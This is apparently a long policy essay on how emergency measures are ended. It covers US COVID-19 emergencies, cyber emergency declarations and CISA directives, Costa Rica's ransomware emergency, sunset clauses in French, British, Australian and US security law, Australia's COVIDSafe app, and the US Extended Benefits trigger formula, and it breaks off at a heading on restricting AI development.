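The United States had two main COVID-19 emergencies under different laws. Congress ended the national emergency in April 2023. The health secretary had declared a separate public health emergency under the Public Health Service Act. Such a declaration lasts 90 days unless renewed, and successive secretaries renewed this one until it ended on 11 May 2023. *WHO Ends COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Designation* (2023), published by the blood bank and transfusion medicine association AABB on the day WHO ended its own emergency, gave the planned US date. Several important measures ended on other dates.

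| Measure | Legal basis | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on removing people from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes | 2020 relief law, amended in December 2022 | 31 March 2023 |
| Duty of laboratories to report COVID-19 test results | 2020 relief law, tied to the public health emergency | 11 May 2023 |
| Wider Medicare cover for remote medical appointments | December 2022 spending law | End of 2024, later extended |
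| Protection from lawsuits for makers and providers of vaccines and treatments | Declaration under a 2005 preparedness law | End of 2024, later extended to the end of 2029 |
| Emergency authorisation of vaccines, tests and drugs | Separate declaration under food and drug law | No fixed date in May 2023 |

Congress had written these laws at different times and for different problems. A company that supplies a vaccine under emergency authorisation needs that authorisation for as long as it sells the product, even if hospitals are no longer crowded. Because the authorisation and the public health emergency had separate legal bases, the health secretary could end the emergency without withdrawing vaccines from pharmacies.

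Medicaid shows why lawmakers may want to separate a policy's end date from an emergency declaration before the emergency ends. States received extra federal money during the public health emergency if they kept people enrolled, but officials renewed the emergency 90 days at a time, so states did not know when normal eligibility checks would resume. In December 2022, Congress set a fixed end date for the enrollment requirement. States could then prepare, but the return to ordinary rules still did a lot of harm. More than 20 million people lost Medicaid coverage over the following year or so, many because of missing paperwork rather than a finding that they were ineligible.

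The drawback of separate end dates is that a temporary measure can continue for years after most people think the emergency is over. Patients and doctors came to rely on remote appointments, so Congress kept extending the Medicare rules for them without making those rules permanent. As with sanctions, these extensions may reflect a real need, but repeated short deadlines make it hard for clinics to plan and give Congress little reason to decide whether the rules should be permanent.

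In the United States, the requirement to report COVID-19 test results ended too soon for monitoring whether the emergency might return. Once laboratories no longer had to report negative results, CDC could not reliably calculate the national share of positive tests from those reports. It retired its COVID-19 Community Levels on 11 May 2023 and relied more on hospital admissions, which hospitals had to report until the end of April 2024.

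## Case histories of cyber emergencies

The United States has been in a national emergency over foreign hacking since April 2015. In that time, federal officials have closed their emergency responses to individual attacks, in one case after about five weeks. Responders to a breach can work through a list of machines to repair, but the national emergency has no comparable list because hacking by hostile states and criminals continues.

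### An emergency over hacking in general

President Obama declared a national emergency over cyber attacks in 2015 with Executive Order 13694, under the same sanctions law as most American emergencies. The order lets the Treasury freeze the property of people behind serious cyber attacks from abroad, such as attacks on power networks or thefts of trade secrets. President Trump renewed the emergency on 24 March 2026. The only reason he gives in his notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), is that these activities "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat". He justified the March 2025 renewal in the same words.

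This reason is hard to disprove. The notice gives no number of attacks or amount of damage, and it names no attacker. Obama's original finding was easier to test because it referred to the "increasing prevalence and severity" of attacks, and either could have stopped increasing. Trump's notice repeats that phrase when it recounts the 2015 order, but justifies the renewal only by saying that the threat continues. A president could keep the sanctions whether attacks fell or rose, by crediting the sanctions for a fall or citing a rise as evidence of growing danger. A year without any serious foreign attack would contradict the notice, but nobody expects such a year, and the most successful spying goes undetected.

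The word "unusual" ought to be easier to challenge. WHO's committee advised ending the COVID-19 emergency partly because the virus was no longer unusual or unexpected. In July 2016, 15 months after declaring the cyber emergency, Obama issued a directive on responding to attacks. *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) begins by calling cyber incidents "a fact of contemporary life". The notices renewing the emergency don't specify how severe an attack has to be. If they did, a defender of the emergency could reasonably reply that most incidents are minor and that severe ones are still unusual.

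Presidents have attached five more orders to the emergency, none of which brought an end date closer. In December 2016 Obama made tampering with data to interfere in elections grounds for sanctions, and sanctioned two Russian intelligence agencies. In January 2021 Trump used the emergency to start work on rules requiring cloud computing companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. In 2023 Biden used it for the part of his AI order that planned to have those companies report foreign customers who trained AI models that could help attackers. In January 2025 Biden widened the grounds for sanctions again, this time to cover ransomware. Four days later, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked the AI order. In June 2025 he narrowed the emergency by limiting the sanctions to foreigners.

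Presidents may keep this emergency going, as with the other sanctions emergencies, so that the sanctions stay in force. That is an argument for a permanent sanctions law, but it doesn't explain why the threat is still extraordinary in the eleventh year.

### Constant contact with adversaries

One influential theory of cyber conflict assumes that hostile activity will never stop. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set it out most fully in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. Because computer networks are interconnected, every state is always within reach of every other, a condition they call "constant contact". Software and equipment also keep changing, so new weaknesses appear and no defence or foothold lasts for long. They conclude that a state that waits for an attack before it responds will fall behind, and that states should act continuously by finding intruders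 early, publishing their tools and disrupting their operations abroad.

US Cyber Command adopted this approach, known as persistent engagement, in 2018. Its supporters think deterrence is a poor fit for cyberspace because deterrence works when the other side does nothing, and states already break into each other's networks every day without doing enough damage to start a war. They therefore see no last attack to wait for and no ceasefire to negotiate. At most, they hope rivals will settle into tacit limits on what they do to each other, which they call "agreed competition". Intrusions would continue at a steady level even if the approach succeeded completely.

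The theory supports a permanent cyber defence but not permanent emergency powers. If it is right, a national emergency is the wrong legal form for most of this work, because something that happens every day needs permanent staff and an ordinary budget. The military's role already has a permanent legal basis. In 2018 Congress confirmed that clandestine military cyber operations count as a traditional military activity, which does not require the president to declare an emergency.

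In a 2019 article, the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey warned that persistent engagement might provoke adversaries as easily as restrain them, and that officials needed some way to tell which was happening. If it does provoke them, a government's own operations could keep the number of attacks above the level that would end its emergency. Waiting for a quiet period would be even less realistic, because each new incident would restart the wait.

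### A declaration that lasts 120 days

In November 2021 Congress created a much narrower emergency power. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security may declare a "significant incident" only if a specific cyber incident has occurred or is about to, and if other available resources are probably insufficient. The declaration lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal civilian networks, coordinate the response and pay for it from a special fund, which can cover expenses such as malware analysis, replacement equipment or contract staff. The declaration gives nobody the power to detain people or seize property, so a mistaken one would do little harm to the public.

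A declaration ends after 120 days, or earlier if the secretary decides it is no longer necessary. The secretary can renew it "as necessary", any number of times. The National Emergencies Act has the same weakness, but renewing a cyber declaration requires more explanation. The secretary must make the decision personally, publish the renewal within 72 hours and immediately notify Congress. The notice must give the reason and planned duration, and justify why ordinary resources are still not enough. The secretary therefore has to address the original capacity test again, although the rule on renewals doesn't mention it.

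The full report to Congress isn't due until 180 days after the declaration, so lawmakers may not see it until two months into the second period. A sunset clause elsewhere in the same part of the U.S. Code ends the power itself on 15 November 2028, so Congress will have to decide by then whether to keep it.

This design seems to be untested. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) estimates that $19.95 million from the 2022 budget was still uncommitted in October 2025, and it lists the same amount for each of 2023 and 2024. Congress had provided $20 million a year, and the missing $50,000 matches the quarter of one per cent that OpenOMB says goes to the department's inspector general. Probably no secretary had made a declaration by then, although one could have done so without spending anything. The requirement for a specific incident may prevent open-ended emergencies,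 or officials may simply have had enough money from other sources.

### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

The federal government had already closed two large incident responses under an older system. Obama's 2016 directive provides for Cyber Unified Coordination Groups, temporary teams in which CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the intelligence agencies manage a major incident together. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) requires a group to dissolve when agencies no longer need the enhanced procedures they keep for incidents that exceed their standing capacity, or when a single agency can manage what remains. Closure therefore depends on the agencies' capacity rather than on whether the attackers have given up. The annex sets no numerical threshold, so officials have to judge when a group should dissolve.

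The Government Accountability Office's audit *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) describes two cyber emergencies. In the first, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update, but SolarWinds estimated that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. Officials formed a coordination group in December 2020, and another the following March after hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers. About 400,000 customers were at risk.

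On 19 April 2021 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, announced that both groups were standing down. In the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), she cited "vastly increased patching and reduction in victims", said standard procedures would cover the remaining work, and predicted more major incidents. Officials could stand the groups down while expecting further attacks because they had tied the groups to two particular breaches.

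Patching was a good measure of progress on Exchange because CISA could count the servers that were still exposed. All 23 civilian agencies that GAO examined had patched or disconnected theirs. But a patch only stops new break-ins through the same flaw. Hackers had also installed small programs called web shells on some servers, which let them return after the patch, so the agencies also had to search their servers for signs of intruders.

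The evidence was weaker for SolarWinds because the Russian intruders had also used legitimate accounts and passwords, which a software update doesn't cancel. Six of the 23 agencies lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks. Some agencies had kept their logs for only 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none, although the intruders had been inside for months before anyone noticed. In June 2021, two months after the group dissolved, several agencies still had work to finish. GAO warned that the intruders might have kept undetected access.

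The SolarWinds group may still have closed at the right time, because the annex's only test is whether agencies still need special coordination. The FBI and the intelligence agencies had no coordination work left, and CISA was managing the remaining work. But people could easily mistake the closure for a judgement that the Russians had gone. Breaking Defense reported that the White House "appeared to signal victory". The annex also requires a review after every group dissolves, a duty that is easy to drop once the urgency has passed. Officials told GAO that they would not formally review the Exchange response.

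### How CISA closed its emergency directives

CISA can also issue emergency directives, which order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw or look for an intruder. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* distinguishes these from binding operational directives, which set longer-term rules. In January 2026, CISA closed ten emergency directives issued between 2019 and 2024, the most it had ever closed at once.

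HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) reprints the agency's reasons for closing them. Seven concerned software flaws that CISA had since added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and a binding operational directive already requires agencies to fix everything in that catalogue. CISA closed the other three, including the SolarWinds directive, because it had achieved their objectives, their requirements no longer matched current risks, and changes in practice had made them obsolete. It gave these reasons for the three together, so outsiders cannot tell how much each closure was due to completed work and how much to outdated instructions.

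SolarWinds and Exchange ended up with several end dates, depending on the measure.

| US measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds coordination group | 16 December 2020 | By 19 April 2021 |
| Exchange coordination group | 16 March 2021 | By 19 April 2021 |
| SolarWinds emergency directive | 13 December 2020 | January 2026 |
| Exchange emergency directive | 3 March 2021 | January 2026 |
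| National emergency over Russia | 15 April 2021 | Still in force after its March 2026 renewal |

Biden declared the Russian emergency four days before the White House announced that the groups responding to one Russian operation were standing down. The emergency covers election interference and other conduct as well as hacking, and it has lasted for years. Its 2026 renewal still cites malicious cyber activity (Federal Register, 2026).

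The directives succeeded less neatly. The law requires CISA to limit them to the shortest time possible. Agencies had finished their Exchange work by January 2022, but CISA did not close the directive until four years later. The delay probably did little harm, because agencies that have patched a server have nothing more to do. But finishing the work does not by itself end an emergency measure. Someone has to check that the work is complete and then close the measure, or the measure has to be written to lapse when the last agency's work passes inspection.

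Moving the seven flaws into the catalogue is the kind of conversion that Greene criticised when governments did it with detention powers. Here it seems harmless, because a government could require its own agencies to repair their software even if nobody had ever declared an emergency. The catalogue will keep growing, but agencies can finish repairing each flaw separately. Work that would once have looked like an emergency is becoming routine. The usual deadline for a repair is three weeks, according to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog*, though CISA has recently set shorter ones, including one of 24 hours.

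CISA still needs emergency directives for new problems. The two most recent at the time of the closures concerned F5 and Cisco products. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the agency has also lost about a third of its staff. There is no sign that the staff losses caused the closures, but a smaller agency might need special help with an incident it could once have handled alone.

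### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. The attack shut down the main tax and customs systems, and the government refused to pay the ransom. On 8 May, his first day as president, Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency for the whole public sector because of the cybercrimes that had affected its computer systems.

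Costa Rica's 2022 ransomware crisis had several possible end dates. Conti, the group behind the first attacks, began shutting down in May. On 31 May another group, Hive, attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals, and staff had to switch off digital medical records and work on paper. The finance ministry restored its main tax and customs systems in June. An emergency limited to Conti could have ended just as the hospitals needed help. Restoring the tax system would not have been enough to end an emergency that covered attacks on public bodies generally.

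Under Costa Rica's emergencies law, an emergency goes through response, rehabilitation and reconstruction, and the government ends it by decree when those phases are complete. The law also sets a maximum of five years. Tying the end of an emergency to recovery makes sense after an earthquake, when officials can list the bridges and houses that need rebuilding. After a cyber attack, restoring a customs database is a similar task, but making the government's computers secure has no obvious end point. The more of this security work officials count as reconstruction, the closer the emergency comes to covering the threat of cyber attacks in general.

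It is unclear whether the government has formally ended the emergency. If it has not, the emergency will expire in May 2027 under the five-year limit, even if officials have forgotten it or find it convenient to keep.

### Attacks that belong to one campaign

The American cases suggest that officials can declare an incident or a repair job over, but not the wider threat. This distinction is harder to apply to campaigns. The significant-incident law covers "a group of related incidents", and the White House's 2016 directive uses similar wording, but neither specifies what makes incidents related. If a shared attacker is enough, a declaration about one Russian break-in could last as long as Russian break-ins continue.

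In April 2024, more than three years after the SolarWinds attack, CISA issued another emergency directive because Russian hackers had stolen emails between Microsoft and federal agencies. The American government attributes both operations to the same intelligence service. If officials had treated them as one incident, the SolarWinds response would have stayed open until the second attack and then started again. CISA instead handled the second operation separately and gave agencies new tasks, such as resetting passwords that the stolen emails might have revealed.

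Incidents are better grouped by whether the same repair would fix them. The thousands of SolarWinds customers who received the tainted update shared one problem, and the owners of vulnerable Exchange servers shared another. The Conti and Hive attacks are harder to classify. Some researchers thought that Conti members were working with Hive, but even if they were, restoring the tax system and restoring hospital records were different jobs. A single declaration could have set a separate end condition for each.

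If incidents are defined narrowly, officials may have to make a new declaration just as the old one ends, because an attacker who loses one route into a network can find another. The significant-incident law partly allows for this by letting the secretary send Congress a single report on several declarations if they substantively concern the same incident. That saves paperwork, but a secretary could also use it to present one long emergency as a series of short ones. Requiring each new declaration to identify what has changed, such as a newly discovered flaw or a new group of victims, would make that harder.

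In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. The hackers relied heavily on stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, so patching alone would not remove them. A water company can close its own response once investigators have traced the intruders' access and the company has replaced the stolen passwords. But the government can't list all the repairs needed to end the whole campaign, because it doesn't know how many other companies have been hacked.

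## How expiry dates and automatic off-switches have performed

After a cyber attack, officials usually have to notice that the work is finished and end the emergency measure themselves. Lawmakers can try to avoid relying on officials' judgment by writing the end into the law beforehand, as a date, a required finding or a formula. Dates have often led to renewals. The clearest example of a formula, in American unemployment insurance, threatened to cut off benefits while unemployment was still high.

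### What cross-country studies show

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) come closest to measuring how well emergencies end. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, they examined how quickly countries regained their earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gives the executive more power during an emergency, and some countries may never have recovered in practice.

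Because emergency powers can outlive a declaration, the state of people's rights is a better measure of recovery than the date the declaration lapsed. But countries with different constitutions also differ in other ways. A country with a history of coups might give its president broad powers and be slow to restore rights, whatever its constitution says about emergencies. The finding is therefore weak evidence that redrafting a constitution would speed up recovery.

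Governments seldom seem to break constitutional time limits on emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful. Their definition covers unlawful declarations and breaches of the constitution during an emergency as well as emergencies that ran past their constitutional length, so at most about 13 per cent ran too long. But a government can also stay within the limit by renewing an emergency lawfully, as in every recorded renewal of the American emergency over Iran, so these figures don't show that the limits shortened emergencies.

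In that dataset, autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, but the pattern changed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely where the rule of law was better. Breaches may be easier to find in countries with independent courts and newspapers, or governments there may have had more rules to follow.

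The pandemic also let researchers compare government responses to the same virus at about the same time. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) counted 99 governments that had declared a state of emergency by 10 May 2020. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 by the extra powers an emergency gives the executive, such as dissolving parliament or censoring the media, and followed each country day by day. An extra tenth of a point on this scale raised the odds of a declaration about as much as a doubling of reported infections. In their conclusion, they call the severity of the epidemic "irrelevant". This overstates the result, because infections were a significant predictor in every version of their main model.

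Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues studied 180 countries in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020), 101 of which had declared an emergency by 12 June 2020. They found no significant link between COVID-19 deaths and the decision to declare an emergency, and 50 governments declared one before anyone in their country had died of the disease. Weak democracies were the most likely to declare an emergency, and governments tended to follow their neighbours. The two studies are compatible, because a government can react to rising infections before the deaths begin.

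Neither study tests time limits. Bjørnskov and Voigt drop a country from their model once it declares an emergency, and Lundgren and colleagues stopped collecting data when many emergencies were only three months old. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that constitutions limit how long emergencies can last and that any law passed during an emergency lapse when it ends. The advice is reasonable, but their evidence is about why governments declare emergencies.

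Counting declarations also misses governments that never make one. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without declaring a state of emergency, and India imposed a national lockdown by executive order. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared democracies whose constitutions offer few extra powers in an emergency. Of those where the executive had little power to rule by decree, 79 per cent declared an emergency, compared with 41 per cent of those where it had a lot. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared emergencies as a separate category for this reason.

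A strict expiry date could therefore push a government towards decrees with no expiry date, and a researcher who counted only declarations would record this as a success. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* reports that fewer countries declared emergencies during the later, much larger waves of COVID-19, but this finding has the same problem. Governments may have learned to manage without special powers, or they may have moved those powers into other laws.

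### Sunset clauses in counter-terrorism law

There is little systematic evidence on sunset clauses. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) write that they "have rarely been the subject of serious study". They add that lawmakers use these clauses especially for controversial laws passed quickly in a crisis, and that promising a later review can help such a law to pass. This makes it hard to compare laws that have an end date with laws that don't, because those with one were more controversial from the start and some might not have passed without it.

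In Australia, a sunset clause helped create a detention power that stayed in force for 17 years and was never used. After the attacks of 2001, the government wanted its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to be able to question and detain people who might have information about terrorism, even if nobody suspected them of a crime. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) recounts that the government won support from both main parties only by adding a three-year sunset clause, with a parliamentary review before the powers expired. In 2006 Parliament extended the powers for another ten years. It repealed the detention power in 2020.

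Sunset clauses are supposed to make legislators look at the evidence again, but British legislators often haven't. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, most debates on renewing counter-terrorism powers have been poorly attended. Parliament renewed the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2003 and 2004, and ended it only after the House of Lords ruled against it. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* reports that in October 2016 the House of Commons renewed without debate the restrictions that had replaced control orders.

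Legislators may also have little evidence to look at. CORDIS's *Evaluating EU terrorism measures* summarises a study of 239 European measures adopted after 2001, few of which had been reviewed. An expiry date can force a vote on a measure even if nobody has evaluated it.

The best case for sunset clauses comes from the United States. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that they restore some of the power over national security that Congress loses to the president. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 partly supports him. Congress set an end date for 16 of the Act's surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was the power to obtain business records. The National Security Agency was using it to collect most Americans' phone records when Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. The power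 expired on 1 June 2015 because the Senate could not agree on renewal. The next day Congress restored it but banned bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not restore it.

The deadline mattered in 2015 because supporters could not keep the programme going by blocking a vote. Congress had also faced a deadline in 2006, but without a public scandal it made most of the powers permanent. The sunset clause gave critics an opportunity, although they could use it only once they knew what the agency was doing.

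A legislature should renew a power that works if the threat remains, so not every renewal is a failure. To find out whether end dates make unnecessary powers end sooner, researchers would need to know which powers were still necessary, and governments keep much of that evidence secret.

### The French state of emergency

Under a 1955 law, the French government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and only Parliament can extend it. Parliament did so six times after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015.

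| Extension passed | New end date | Main circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | The Paris attacks |
| February 2016 | May 2016 | Continuing threat |
| May 2016 | July 2016 | European football championship and Tour de France |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | The Nice attack |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | Presidential and parliamentary elections |
| July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a replacement law |

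France's state of emergency nearly ended after eight months. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that it would finish on 26 July. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week Parliament had voted to extend the emergency for another six months. The attack had happened while the emergency was in force, but any politician who let it lapse after Nice would still have had to explain why.

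The end dates did allow Parliament to change the powers. In May 2016 it extended the emergency without the power to search homes on police authority alone. Police had carried out more than 3,000 such searches in the first three months, and by May they had already searched the most useful targets. Parliament restored the power after the attack in Nice.

The last extension gave Parliament time to pass a new counter-terrorism law in October 2017, two days before the emergency ended. Under the law, officials could still close places of worship, set up security zones and confine a person to one town. They could also still search homes, but now needed a judge's approval. Johnson criticises this change, but not all the measures became permanent immediately. Parliament had set the most disputed ones to expire at the end of 2020. It then extended them by seven months because the pandemic had disrupted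 its timetable, and removed the end date in July 2021.

The French measures outlasted two sets of expiry dates. Elected majorities approved each step, and further attacks occurred during those years, so the decisions may have been right. But each vote was about whether the threat continued, and Parliament never specified a level of threat, or of ordinary police capacity, at which the measures would no longer be needed.

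### Two French trials of automated surveillance

France has also put expiry dates on automated systems. A 2015 intelligence law let the security services run algorithms on telecoms networks to look for signs of terrorism, as a trial until the end of 2018. The algorithms search communications data, which records who contacted whom and when but not what they wrote. The algorithms flag suspicious patterns without naming anyone, and the services need separate permission to identify the person.

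The first algorithm started only in the autumn of 2017. At about the same time, Parliament extended the trial to the end of 2020 in the law that replaced the state of emergency, with almost no results to consider. It extended the trial by another year because of the pandemic, then made the technique permanent in July 2021. Much of the evidence on how well it worked was classified. In 2024 Parliament also allowed the services to use it against foreign interference, again as a trial.

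The second system analyses security camera footage. In 2023 Parliament passed a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed a trial of software to detect events such as abandoned bags or dangerous crowding, but not to recognise faces. *Amendement N° CL44*, by Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, reproduces the wording that set the trial to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

Parliament tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a transport security bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, notes that the Constitutional Council rejected the amendment in April 2025 because it had no connection with that bill. The trial had already expired in March, and that end date had not changed when deputies returned to the subject in December. The sunset clause therefore worked for at least eight months, but only because lawmakers had attached the extension to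 an unrelated bill.

The Sénat, the upper house, reviewed the results and found them too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software or abandoning it. It considered this one of several reasons to continue the trial. One speaker in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, agreed that the first period had been too short but accepted that an experiment shouldn't go on for ever.

The next attempt came in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which set a new end date of 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games. Guitton and colleagues proposed allowing the software only during the Olympics, from 1 to 17 February 2030. As a fallback, *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the trial in 2026. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension. Deputies rejected all three proposals.

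By the following spring the government wanted a later expiry date. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) records a debate on 20 May about extending the trial again and widening its scope. A government amendment at the Assemblée nationale would change the expiry year in the law from 2027 to 2030.

If poor results and good results both justify more time, the trial can never fail. There is still a reasonable argument for some extra time, because the software needs to learn what a dangerous crowd looks like on a particular camera, and a few months of events may not be enough to judge it.

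### Australia's contact-tracing app

In April 2020 the Australian government released COVIDSafe, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. If someone tested positive, health officials could use these records to find people who might have caught the virus. Parliament passed a privacy law for the app the following month. The law set no expiry date, but it required the health minister to end data collection once satisfied that the app was no longer needed to control COVID-19, or no longer likely to be effective in doing so. The minister also needed a recommendation from the Chief Medical Officer, according to *Privacy obligations regarding COVIDSafe and COVID app data* by the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator.

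The minister made this finding on 31 July 2022, and it took effect on 16 August (Australian Department of Health and Aged Care, *Additional legacy information on the COVIDSafe app*, 2023). In the legal text, he declared himself satisfied that "use of COVIDSafe is no longer required" (Australian Government, 2022). He didn't have to find that the virus had gone, and Australia was then in the middle of a large wave of infections.

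After the minister's finding, the law required officials to stop collecting data, delete what they held and tell the remaining users to remove the app. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care promised in *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* that it would keep none of the data and that the privacy regulator would check. Information Age reported in *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app* that the special legislation would lapse within 90 days.

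The decision came late. The Independent's *‘Please uninstall’* reported that data was last uploaded in May 2021, some 15 months before the shutdown, and that state health authorities had not used the database in 2022. Keeping the app running cost about A$75,000 a month. The law required the minister to act once he was satisfied, but set no date by which he had to consider the question. A new government, elected in May 2022, closed the app its political opponents had launched, much as new American presidents have ended emergencies declared by their predecessors.

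### Why the app ended and the French systems continued

The most obvious difference is that COVIDSafe didn't work. iPhone users had to keep their phones unlocked for it to run properly, and its Bluetooth tracking was unreliable. No agency depended on the app, whereas the French security services and police wanted to keep their tools. If COVIDSafe had found thousands of infected people, the minister could have kept it running under the same law. The Australian case is therefore weak evidence that a required finding works better than an expiry date.

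Some differences in the laws probably did matter. Australia made it a crime to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. Police could not come to rely on the data for investigations, so they had no reason to lobby for the app once it was no longer needed for contact tracing. In France, officials found new uses for both systems, and each new use gave another group a reason to keep them.

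The Australian law also treated ineffectiveness as a reason to stop using COVIDSafe, so the minister could end it without proving that the pandemic was over. If the rule had depended only on the threat from the virus, the app could have continued indefinitely. French lawmakers had no comparable rule for a trial with unclear results, and they extended the trial of the video software.

Before a trial of crowd-monitoring software begins, drafters could specify how many real incidents it must detect, how many false alarms are acceptable and who will count them. If the results were still unclear on the last day, the system would switch off, and anyone who wanted it back would have to propose a new trial. This would occasionally end a useful system that needed another few months of testing. That mistake would do little harm with crowd-monitoring software, since people can still watch the cameras,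 but it could do much more with a system that had no human substitute.

### A formula that switches itself off

The US Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, pays unemployed people for longer when jobs are scarce. It normally adds 13 weeks for workers who have used up their regular benefits, which last 26 weeks in most states. A formula in the law determines when each state starts and stops paying.

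| Unemployment measure | Required level | Required increase |
|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, averaged over 13 weeks (all states) | At least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years |
| Total rate, averaged over three months (optional for states) | At least 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same months in either of the previous two years |

The Hawaii Department of Labor explains that the insured rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. The total rate is the familiar one, which counts everyone looking for work. A state pays Extended Benefits if it meets both conditions in either row that applies to it. The formula is also a termination trigger, because payments stop when the state no longer meets those conditions, subject to a minimum period of 13 weeks.

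The programme requires unemployment to have risen, not just to be high, because some states have high unemployment even in good years, and a fixed level alone could keep the programme running there permanently. Comparing a state with its own recent past distinguishes a recession from a long-standing weakness in the local economy. But a long recession becomes part of that recent past, so a state can stop meeting the requirement while its unemployment is still high.

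Suppose unemployment in a state was 5 per cent in early 2007 and 2008, jumped to 9.5 per cent in 2009, then rose to 10 per cent and stayed there. The state uses the total unemployment rate. It may choose the more favourable of the comparison years, so it compares its current rate with the lowest earlier one.

| Early in | Unemployment | Compared with the lowest of the previous two years | Compared with the lowest of the previous three years |
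|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10% | 200%: benefits on | 200%: benefits on |
| 2011 | 10% | 105%: benefits off | 200%: benefits on |
| 2012 | 10% | 100%: benefits off | 105%: benefits off |

In 2011 the two-year test would stop the payments even though one worker in ten was still unemployed. It would also stop them if the rate settled at 20 per cent, because any rate that stays level for long enough fails a test that requires an increase. To keep passing, the unemployment rate would have to rise by about 5 per cent of its own value every year, so a state that started at 6.5 per cent would need a rate of almost 17 per cent after twenty years.

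After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Department of Labor expected many states to lose Extended Benefits by early spring 2011, even though their unemployment rates would still be above 6.5 per cent. To avoid this, Congress passed an amendment in December 2010 that let states lengthen the formula's comparison period from two years to three until the end of 2011.

Each state still had to change its own law. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Provide Temporary Changes to the Extended Benefit Triggers* (2011) became law as an emergency measure on 18 February, just in time for the spring deadline. By August, 33 states had adopted the longer comparison period for the total unemployment rate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011).

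Adding a year to the comparison only postponed the problem, as the last row of the example shows. The US Department of Labor's *Extension and Modification of Emergency Unemployment Compensation, 2008 (EUC08)* told states in February 2012 that Congress had extended the temporary rules again. This kept the comparison at three years, but by then three years reached back only to 2009, when unemployment was already high. Many states stopped paying Extended Benefits during 2012, while national unemployment was still around 8 per cent.

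The insured rate can also fail because it counts only people on regular benefits, so a worker who uses those up drops out of the figure without finding a job. If 100 out of 1,000 covered workers are claiming regular benefits, the rate is 10 per cent. If, six months later, 60 of them have moved on to Extended Benefits and 40 people are claiming regular ones, the rate is 4 per cent. That is below the required 5, so the state stops paying Extended Benefits to the 60 people who have used up their regular ones. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* blames a change to the formula under President Reagan for ending payments during the COVID-19 crisis, when many workers still relied on them.

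The law could correct the first fault by comparing current unemployment with the average for the three years before the recession began, and by using those same years until the payments stopped. If unemployment never returned to that level, the programme could continue indefinitely, so legislators would eventually have to decide whether to accept the new rate as normal. Under the 1970 formula, the new rate counts as normal after about two years, even if unemployment has not fallen. Counting people on Extended Benefits when calculating the rate would correct the second fault.

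## Proposed and actual end conditions for restrictions on AI development

The American unemployment formula failed because its definition of normal kept changing. A fixed limit on AI development can also fail, because developers learn to build more capable systems with the same resources, so a threshold that blocks dangerous systems this year may allow them next year. Researchers have nonetheless proposed ways to decide when such a limit should end. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also paused and resumed parts of its own work several times.

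### A limit that loosens by itself

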